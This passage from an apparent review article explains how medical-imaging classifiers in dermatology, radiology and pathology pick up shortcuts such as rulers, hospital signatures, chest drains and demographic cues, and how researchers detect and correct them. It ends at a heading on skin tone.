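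In the 2019 study, the researchers also trained networks on maps of five structures that dermatologists look for, such as the pigment network (a mesh of brown lines). Adding the maps to the full image did not improve the results, and networks trained on the maps alone did worse than networks trained on the surrounding skin. The maps were coarse, which may partly explain these results.

Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations for why the lesion's surroundings are informative even though individual artifacts are weak cues. Networks may combine many weak cues into a strong one, or they may use differences in equipment and procedure that people cannot see. They think the second explanation is more probable, and the experiments with compression and camera traces in ordinary photographs make it plausible. Distinguishing what a network has learned from what merely correlates in the data requires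 separate methods. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method on skin-cancer classifiers with planted artifacts.

### Training a network to ignore seven artifacts

The 2020 study also tried to remove the shortcuts with a method called Learning Not to Learn. A shared part of the network computes features, one branch uses them for the diagnosis, and seven further branches use them to detect the seven artifacts. These branches learn to detect the artifacts as well as they can, while the shared part learns to make their task harder. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the shared part and $\eta$ for the size of a training step, each update has the form

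$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\Big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{diagnosis}} - 0.3 \sum_{a=1}^{7} \nabla_\theta L_a\Big) ,$$

where $L_a$ is the error in detecting artifact $a$. The minus sign before the sum rewards features that reveal less about the artifacts.

A network that stops using a shortcut may score lower on an ordinary test set, so Bissoto and colleagues built "trap sets". They strengthened the correlations between artifacts and diagnosis in the training images and reversed them in the test images. A network that relies on artifacts should do badly on such a test.

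An unmodified ResNet-18 had an AUC of 44.7% on the trap test, slightly worse than guessing. The method raised this to 51.4%, still about chance. Averaging the surroundings did better, at 62.4%, even though it cannot remove hair or bubbles on top of the lesion. On the Atlas, the method raised the AUC from 72.2% to 76.0% for dermoscopic images and from 65.8% to 68.2% for clinical images, which are taken with an ordinary camera.

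The study's largest gain, from 63.4% to 70.1% on the Atlas's clinical images, is hard to interpret because the corrected network was a ResNet-152 and the uncorrected one had a different design. Larger training sets and deeper artifact branches did not improve the results. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the debiasing methods of the time could not solve the problem for skin lesions. Their trap sets are much more biased than the original collections, so they test the method in an extreme case.

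### Five classifiers and their counterfactual images

The experiments so far tested cues that someone had already listed. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator for each of five classifiers to alter a photograph until the classifier's output changed. Dermatologists then described whatever differences they noticed between the versions. If the "malignant" version of a lesion had darker pigment and more brown spots on the skin around it than the "benign" version, the classifier presumably used those features.

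The generator $G$ receives an image $x$ and a target $c$ between 0 and 9, which stands for one of ten equal ranges of the classifier's output $f$. Its training rewards realistic images that also satisfy

$$f(G(x,c)) \approx \frac{c}{10} + 0.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad G(G(x,c),\,c_x) \approx x ,$$

where $c_x$ is the range in which the original image falls. The first condition gives the altered image the desired score. The second requires the generator to be able to undo the change, which keeps the altered image close to the original.

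The training uses a second network to judge realism, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. In an earlier version of the technique, this network compared generated images with real images that had the same classifier score. This could produce misleading changes, because if high-scoring images happened to contain more hair, the generator would learn to add hair even when the classifier ignored it. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing generated images with real images of all kinds.

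Two dermatologists then examined pairs of altered images made from 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs. They did not know which classifier a pair belonged to or which version was meant to look malignant. For each pair, they said which image looked more like a melanoma and listed the differences, at first in their own words and later with the help of a list compiled from those answers.

For all five classifiers and both kinds of photograph, the most common difference was the darkness of the lesion's pigment. Darker pigment counted towards melanoma, as it does for dermatologists, except when ModelDerm, an academic classifier, was given dermoscopic images, which were absent from its training. Some classifiers also used more specific signs, such as an irregular pigment network or a blue-white veil over the lesion. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*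 (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of pigmentation in 21 other melanoma classifiers, though its alterations changed other features too.

The skin around the lesion also mattered, and here the classifiers differed from one another:

| Feature outside the lesion | Effect on the classifiers | Possible medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in clinical ones | Location on the body |
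| Pronounced skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others | Location, age or sun exposure |
| Brown spots | Direction depends on the classifier | Age or sun exposure |
| Pink tint over the whole image | Direction depends on the classifier | None; probably lighting or camera settings |

In one case, the smartphone app Scanoma classified a benign lesion as a melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. The dermatologists also noted darker surrounding skin in many of the "malignant" versions of clinical photographs, which could be due to shadows, camera settings or skin tone. Reflections mattered only occasionally.

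Several of these features are hard to classify as core or spurious. Brown spots are somewhat informative because sun exposure is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline uses them to diagnose it. The tint is the clearest shortcut. In a separate test of tint, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection by a fixed amount. DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, gave pinker images lower melanoma scores, while Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the altered pairs had suggested. The largest average change for any colour was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1.

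Colour was the only feature they could test this way, because no reliable tool could add a feature such as an irregular pigment network while leaving everything else unchanged. The evidence for the other features therefore depends on the generator. How often the dermatologists noted a feature is also an uncertain measure of its influence, because it depends on how many photographs the feature applies to and how easy the change is to see. The audit provides little evidence about rare cues such as patches, and it cannot identify a pattern that dermatologists have no words for.

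The dermatologists' agreement with a classifier did not reliably indicate its accuracy. They agreed most often with Scanoma about which image of a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers diagnosed real photographs better. All five classifiers did poorly on a separate set of 282 clinical images not used to train any of them.

### Products and research models

Two of the five classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were apps that anyone could download. DeGrave and colleagues extracted the networks from the Android versions and checked that their copies gave the same or nearly the same outputs as the apps. The results therefore apply to networks that consumers were using in 2023, but not to every part of the apps. For instance, users of Smart Skin Cancer Detection draw a box around the lesion, whereas the researchers always used the centre of the picture.

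The other three were research models. DeepDerm used the original classifier's training data. Another imitated the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition but used three networks instead of ninety. The third was a 2018 version of ModelDerm. A later version received European approval, but its developers declined to share it, so this audit doesn't show whether the approved product has the same dependencies.

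Winkler and colleagues' ink experiment is the strongest evidence about a product, because it tested an approved network on new photographs in which the researchers had controlled the ink. The lesion-removal and debiasing experiments used research networks, most of them trained on only a few thousand images, so they are better evidence about the public image collections than about any system in use.

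The colour-shift test used dermoscopic images, whereas people using the apps usually take ordinary phone photographs in whatever light is available. Lighting varies more in such photographs, so dependence on colour could matter more for the apps, but the test did not measure this.

### Scoring whole collections with MONET

The audit took a lot of expert time, because the dermatologists needed about half an hour for every twenty pairs. Some of the same group also worked on MONET (short for "medical concept retriever"), an image-text model that labels images automatically. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues present it in *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*. Its training material came from publicly available medical literature and textbooks, according to *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, a post by its developers.

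MONET works much like CLIP. An image scores higher for a concept such as "ulcer" when its vector is closer to the vector for that phrase. Researchers can therefore score a whole collection for a new concept without asking dermatologists to label each image.

The developers use these scores to audit data and models. To audit data, they look for concepts that are unusually common in one part of a collection, such as the malignant images or the images from one hospital. To audit a model, they look for concepts that are more common among its errors than among its correct answers, much as Bias-to-Text does with captions. They can also use the scores as inputs to a new classifier, whose weights show how much each concept counts towards a diagnosis.

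Scores for artifacts need separate checks, because medical texts usually describe the disease in an image and may not mention a ruler beside the lesion.

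## Which shortcuts have been found in X-rays, endoscopy, pathology and ECGs?

The best-documented shortcut in chest X-rays is the hospital that took the image, which is harder to notice than a ruler in a skin photograph.

### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%), partly because the Mount Sinai labels also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

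A neural network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did much worse within each source, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The pooled figure is higher because telling the two hospitals apart already goes a long way towards predicting the label. Suppose someone ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image without looking at the lungs. If $p$ is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $q$ is the share of the other images that come from NIH, then

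$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{p+q}{2} .$$

In the whole collection, $p$ is about 91% and $q$ about 80%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. A network could also separate images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without error. The researchers realised only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

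To test whether pneumonia networks use this information, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. In a recent benchmark, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) likewise found that reliance on shortcuts depended on how strongly the training data linked the cue to the label.

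### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, training networks on 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data, where both kinds of image came from the same region, also did poorly on images from elsewhere. Using simpler networks or stricter labels did not eliminate the drop in performance.

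Attribution maps highlighted the image edges, the shoulders and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that a change this large was very unlikely by chance. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that the letters can change the model's prediction but not how often they do.

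Testing at another hospital would not expose every such cue. The patients' position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so a network could use it and still do well on the external test. Some of the remaining performance on that test may therefore also have come from shortcuts. Careful data collection seems to help with some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

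### Chest drains and other traces of treatment

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a difference that could not be seen in the overall AUC of 0.87. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

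Cases with and without drains may also differ in how visible the air is, so this comparison alone does not isolate the drain's effect. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives better evidence that networks respond to the drain itself. In two X-ray collections, networks gave higher pneumothorax probabilities to images with drains. In the collection with the necessary labels, they did so even for patients without pneumothorax.

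In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of MedCLIP, a vision-language model for medical images. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among images with drains and 0.812 among images without. The small gap is weak evidence about whether MedCLIP relies on drains, because within each group either all the images had a drain or none did, so the drain could not help to separate sick from healthy patients. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of five images that the researchers inspected, three had a drain despite the label "no drain".

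Labels are a general problem. CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, has no drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a classifier to supply them. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, and only its most confident predictions were kept.

Concept methods have found similar cues without drain labels. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested how a model that accepts images and text tells normal from abnormal X-rays in CheXpert. One of the concepts the model used most was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automates the next step by picking out the spurious concepts among the features of a sparse autoencoder on the same collection. *RoentMod* (2025), which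 edits real X-rays to make counterfactual images, gives evidence that networks trained on many diagnoses at once may also use one finding as a substitute for another that often accompanies it.

A model that relies on some of these cues could test well at every hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that relies on signs of common medical practice, such as the drain used to treat a pneumothorax, may generalise well but be of little use in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain.

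### Stains and scanners in pathology

Laboratories colour tissue slices with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, but their recipes, timing and scanners differ. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied slides of six cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with contributions from many institutions. Networks trained to identify the contributing institution reached AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998. A network given only patient characteristics, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the other networks' accuracy. Standard methods for evening out the colours lowered the AUCs, but they stayed above 0.85 on average, partly because the slides also differed in texture.

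Howard and colleagues then tested whether this mattered for medical predictions. Slides from one institution normally end up in both the training and the test data. When the researchers put all of an institution's slides in one or the other, performance fell for 51 of the 56 features that networks had been able to predict, such as mutations and tumour stage. For 20 of them, the networks no longer did significantly better than chance. Real differences between patient populations may account for some of the decline, but the original scores were too high either way.

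*Biased data, biased AI* compares two networks of the same design on 8,579 slides from this archive. Features from a network trained on images of everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and those from a network trained to classify cancers did so with more than 86%. The cancer network's features therefore contained more information about the institution, though training on any task with tissue slides might have had a similar effect.

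Larger models have not solved the problem. Pathology software increasingly builds on foundation models, networks pretrained on huge numbers of slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the medical centre affected ten of these models to widely varying degrees. A later benchmark, PathoROB, uses a robustness index that measures whether slides with similar activations share a tissue or cancer type rather than a medical centre, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites PathoROB results for 20 models, which remained sensitive to non-biological differences. It also cites an experiment in which identical slides were scanned on different scanners. The predicted probabilities shifted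 even though the AUC hardly changed, similar to what happened with surgical ink.

### One workflow on four datasets

Most of these studies only demonstrate the shortcut. Pahde and colleagues followed artifacts through their Reveal2Revise loop, from detection to correction. They used real artifacts and also planted one in a single class of each dataset, so they knew exactly where it was.

| Dataset | Task | Real artifacts | Planted artifact |
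|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin images | Eight lesion types | Rulers, band-aids, skin markers, reflections | Black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir, 10,662 endoscopy images | Disease or no disease | Insertion tubes, mostly without disease | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
| CheXpert, 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or not | Pacemakers, mostly with enlarged hearts | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
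| PTB-XL, 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs) | 23 heart conditions | None examined | Constant signal in the first second of one lead, in 50% of cases with a thickened left ventricle |

The next table compares three ways of searching convolutional networks for these artifacts: applying SpRAy at a hidden layer, grouping units by relevance, and using PCX to describe a network's usual strategies.

| Artifact | SpRAy | Grouping of units | PCX |
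|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Outlying group | Outlying units | Not reported |
| Insertion tube | Group, but not outlying | Group of units | One strategy |
| Pacemaker | Outlying group | Outlying units | No clear strategy |
| Black circle | Outlying group | Outlying units | One strategy |
| Timestamp | Outlying group | Group of units | One strategy |
| Brightness | Outlying group | Missed | One strategy |
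| ECG noise | Group, but not outlying | Outlying units | One strategy |

In the ECG network, PCX found a strategy that covered 50% of the test recordings, the same share that contained the planted noise. Two units also stood out, although the paper's summary lists the noise among the cues for which units may not stand out. In a vision transformer, SpRAy and PCX still found the brightness change, but PCX did not find the timestamp.

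The next step was to use a CAV to find more affected images. At the best layers, it ranked the images almost perfectly for band-aids, rulers, timestamps and brightness. Results for pacemakers depended heavily on the layer. In one network, the AUC was 0.70 at an early layer and 0.98 at a later one. CAVs usually did better than the best single unit, but one unit in another network ranked pacemaker images better than any CAV did. Some high-ranking images without an artifact label contained rulers, pacemakers or faint ink that the original annotators had missed. The CAVs in this test were trained on existing artifact labels, which is easier than starting from the few images a search first finds.

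Locating the artifact within an image was less reliable. For timestamps, the best heatmap put 74% of its relevance on the right area, and the best overlap between the predicted and true areas was 68% of their combined area. For the black circle, the best overlap was 16%, because the networks responded to the circle's border rather than the whole dark region.

### What correction changed

Pahde and colleagues measured accuracy on clean test images and on "attacked" ones, where they had added the artifact to every class. The results for ResNet-50, clean first and attacked second, were:

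| Correction | ISIC2019, black circle | HyperKvasir, timestamp | CheXpert, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
| Penalty on using the artifact's pixels | 84% / 51% | 97% / 82% | Not tested |
| Penalty on sensitivity to the CAV | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |
| CAV direction removed for all images | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| CAV direction removed only under conditions, such as signs of the artifact | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |

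Penalizing the model's sensitivity to the CAV worked best here and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Removing the direction everywhere was riskier. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, it cut accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%, while conditional removal kept it at 84%.

In the ECG network, noise lowered overall accuracy only from 96% to 94% but raised false alarms for a thickened ventricle from 0% to 43%. The CAV penalty reduced these false alarms to 9%, and removing the direction reduced them to 2%.

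The CAV corrections largely failed for vision transformers. The penalty eliminated measured sensitivity to the CAV on all three image datasets, but accuracy rose only from 27% to 31% on attacked skin images and stayed at 42% on attacked endoscopy images. The transformer evidently still responded to the artifact in ways that this single direction did not capture. Penalising the artifact's pixels helped more, raising accuracy to 59% on the skin images and 54% on the endoscopy images.

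All these corrections target planted artifacts. The study detected pacemakers, insertion tubes and rulers but did not measure whether correcting for them makes a network more accurate on real patients.

### Cues with a medical meaning

A pacemaker is harder to dismiss as a shortcut than a planted timestamp, because it shows that the patient has a heart condition. In CheXpert, pacemakers appear more often with enlarged hearts. However, doctors implant them to control the heart's rhythm, and a patient with one may have a heart of normal size. A network that relies on the pacemaker could wrongly report an enlarged heart in that patient and miss one in a patient without the device. The pacemaker is spurious if the network's task is to report heart size, but useful evidence if the task is to estimate the patient's overall risk of heart disease.

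Colour raises a different problem because the spurious and valid signals can occupy the same pixels and similar directions in the activations. Pahde and colleagues give the example of colour patterns in a skin lesion, which a network may not represent separately from natural differences in skin tone. Removing one could then damage the other. Stains cause the same problem in pathology. In Howard and colleagues' experiments, converting slides to greyscale did the most to hide which institution they came from, but it also removes the colour contrast that the dyes create between cell nuclei and the surrounding tissue.

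## Does a classifier's output depend on race, sex, age or skin tone?

As with a pacemaker, it can be hard to decide whether a patient's age, sex or race is a legitimate cue or a spurious one. They correlate with many diagnoses, sometimes for medical reasons and sometimes because of who gets tested or how doctors record the results. Researchers call them protected attributes because discrimination laws often cover them. They can affect the whole image, so an attribution map is little help. Researchers instead test whether the output changes when they change the attribute, either in the network's activations or in the image.

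### A protected attribute as a CAV

TCAV can treat a protected attribute like any other concept. For example, a researcher can fit a CAV for "female" from pictures of women and a comparison set, then test whether it raises the score for the class "apron".

Kim and colleagues, who introduced TCAV, tried this on two widely used ImageNet networks, neither of which had sex or race among its classes. The "female" concept was highly relevant to "apron", and a race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball", more strongly in the layers near the output. They compared four race concepts (Latino, East Asian, African and Caucasian), but in the text they mention only "a particular race". For related concepts like these, the comparison set consists of examples of the other concepts, so a group's score depends on which other groups the researcher includes.

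These two results come from a demonstration of the method, and Kim and colleagues did not check them by changing the person in the picture. Repeating the test with fresh random pictures, as TCAV requires, guards against a meaningless CAV, but not against one that captures something else along with the intended concept. For example, when the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example pictures of CEOs contained suits and ties. A "female" CAV could likewise include hair length, clothing or background. Sorting pictures by a CAV before using it is an easy way to notice this.

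### Changing the attribute in the image

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept by intervention. If $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, the effect of concept $C$ is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)] ,$$

where $do(C=1)$ means that someone has made the concept present and left everything else alone. To measure the effect of "male" on the class "doctor", one would replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position, and record how much the output changes. Simply comparing existing pictures of male and female doctors would mix in every other difference between them.

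The researchers compared this measure with TCAV on four sets of images, and the table below gives results for two of them. In one, a network classified bars as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's colour. In the other, a network classified celebrity photographs as showing men or women, and the concept was blonde hair, which an image generator could add or remove.

| Concept and its share in the two classes | Causal effect | TCAV score |
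|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair, 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair, 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 1.00 |

TCAV and the causal effect disagree partly because they measure different things. TCAV counts how many images a concept pushes towards the class, however slightly, while the causal effect measures the size of the change. They also disagree because concepts occur together, which is the reason Goyal and colleagues emphasise.

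Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the second is 1 for a kitchen and 0 for any other background. The apron score is twice the second unit, so the network uses only the kitchen. The example pictures show 100 women, 80 of them in kitchens, and 100 men, 20 of them in kitchens. A CAV computed as the difference between the two averages is

$$v = (1,\; 0.8) - (0,\; 0.2) = (1,\; 0.6) .$$

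The gradient of the apron score is $(0, 2)$, and its dot product with $v$ is 1.2 for every image. The TCAV score for "female" is therefore 1, even though replacing a woman with a man in the same kitchen does not change the apron score. Repeating the test with new pictures would not fix this if women still appeared in kitchens more often. If both sets of examples had equal shares of kitchens, the CAV would be $(1, 0)$ and its dot product with the gradient would be 0.

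The causal test works only if the edit changes the attribute and nothing else. A generator trained on the same pictures may have learned to associate women with kitchens, and may change the background too. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator. In their experiment with coloured digits, a dummy concept unrelated to the images had an estimated effect of 0.003, while changing the digit itself had an effect of 0.152. A generator that fails these checks is probably unreliable, but passing them doesn't prove that the estimates are right.

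### Faces that differ in one attribute

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) provides edited copies of the test pictures in two existing face collections. Each edit changes a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and keeps the attributes which that attribute does not cause. Deciding what to keep requires judgement. For instance, beards and hairlines correlate with hair length but do not cause it, so an edit that adds a beard should not shorten the hair.

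A classifier is counterfactually fair if such edits leave its output unchanged. It satisfies group fairness if it performs equally for the groups as they actually occur, for example with equal error rates. The paper finds that image classifiers can satisfy the first condition and fail the second when another attribute correlates with the sensitive one. For example, the apron classifier ignores the person's sex, but its average score in the example pictures is 1.6 for women and 0.4 for men. An audit that only edits the sex of the face would miss this difference.

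*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) applies the same idea to medical images, using a generator that changes self-reported race. It assumes that an image results from race and factors independent of race, such as anatomy and imaging conditions. That assumption is questionable for the public X-ray collections, where Black patients are on average several years younger than White patients. A generator could therefore make the lungs look younger when it changes race from White to Black, and a radiologist who cannot recognise race in an X-ray would struggle to notice the error.

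### Networks that recognise race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also worked on images from other hospitals.

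The researchers could not find the feature that let the networks predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Removing information about bone density hardly affected the networks' performance, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. Even at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels, they did better than chance. Gichoya and colleagues worry that a diagnostic network could misclassify patients by relying on race without any radiologist noticing.

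Later work suggests that how an image was taken partly explains this ability. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the X-ray view is a major contributor. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos. They predicted race much less accurately, apparently through other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

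A network trained to recognise race shows only that the image contains information about race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the X-ray study, therefore also examined a network trained to detect disease. The researchers froze it, replaced its final layer, and trained the new layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, which they took as a sign that the network had implicitly learned to recognise race.

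### Why recognition does not prove use

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) repeated this test with networks that could not have learned about race from diagnosing patients. The table shows how well a new final layer recognised each group in CheXpert.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
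| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, yet its features were as useful for recognising race as those of the disease networks. Being able to recognise race from a network's features therefore doesn't show that disease training caused the network to encode race, let alone that its diagnoses depend on race. Failing to recognise race would be more informative, since the original final layer can only use information that is in the features.

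Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the disease network used race or sex. The main direction that separated sick from healthy patients showed no obvious pattern by either, but the scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were slightly shifted for Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they caution that their plots could miss weak effects.

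With the same threshold for all patients, the network wrongly labelled sick Black patients "no finding" more often than the 20% target, by 3 percentage points in CheXpert and 5 in MIMIC-CXR, another large X-ray collection. Resampling the test images to balance race, age and how common the disease was largely removed these differences, except for pleural effusion, which the network was still worse at detecting in Black patients in CheXpert. The cause could be a racial shortcut, too few training examples or faulty labels, and resampling cannot correct the labels.

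### Fairness gaps at home and at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR with different tasks, methods and settings. For each network, they measured how accurately a new final layer could predict a protected attribute. They also measured the fairness gap, which is the difference in the rate of missed disease between two groups. It reached 30 points between age groups.

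Gaps tended to be larger in networks from which the attribute was easier to predict. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. This is better evidence of shortcuts than one successful recognition test, but something else about the training could affect both measures. The corrections are more convincing because they intervene on the network. For enlarged hearts, ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults. Giving more weight to the worst-performing group, or training the network to hide the attribute, closed this gap with little loss of AUC. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) also narrowed age-related gaps by erasing demographic information from the activations. Rane and colleagues' ICON method identified sex as a shortcut in a network that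 predicts binge drinking from brain scans.

The corrections did not reliably hold at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five other X-ray collections. Networks that were more accurate on MIMIC-CXR were usually more accurate elsewhere, but those that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were often not fairer elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another test, a network trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between the sexes for "no finding" there, but a gap of 3.2 points on MIMIC-CXR. It called sick patients healthy more often on MIMIC-CXR than on CheXpert, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

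A developer may have data from only one hospital when choosing a network. Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about the attribute led, on average, to smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the first hospital. A plausible reason is that a network can balance its errors across groups at one hospital while still relying on a link between the attribute and disease that differs at another.

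### One threshold for every group

Error rates can also differ between groups when a network ranks patients equally well in every group. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that record race. No model had a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. Yet at the shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. In those models, the median difference was 12 extra false positives per 100 images without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

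This pattern arises when one group's scores are higher overall, as when surgical ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, which is sensible because it takes little work. But equal AUCs do not show that a model's scores don't depend on race. If a model added a fixed amount to the score of every patient in one group, the ranking within that group would stay the same, and so would the group's AUC.

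### When an attribute may inform a diagnosis

Whether a model should ignore an attribute depends partly on the disease. Yang and colleagues note that sex is a causal factor in breast cancer, and argue that in such cases a model's reliance on an attribute should match its real effect. Doctors and epidemiologists routinely take age and sex into account, so making a model ignore them could discard useful information. Glocker and colleagues cite some fairness researchers who argue that fair predictions can even require using group membership.

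There is also a statistical argument for using these attributes. A risk score is calibrated if, among patients with a score of 30%, about 30% have the disease. When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect score generally cannot be calibrated for every group and also have equal error rates. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on predicting the label "no finding", networks with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. Enforcing equal error rates can also make a model worse for everyone.

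The argument against using such attributes is strongest for race. The link between race and disease may be due to differences in income or access to care, and it can change between places and over time. If doctors have underdiagnosed a group in the past, the labels will make that group look healthier than it is, and a model that uses race will underdiagnose the group too. A patient's individual circumstances would often be a better guide than a racial average.

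Yang and colleagues leave it to those who deploy the model to decide whether an attribute is relevant. Even a relevant attribute doesn't justify letting a network infer it from the pixels, because the inference may be wrong and its influence may be hard to detect. Entering age or sex as a separate input makes the model's dependence on it easier to measure and adjust.

### Skin tone in the concept labels

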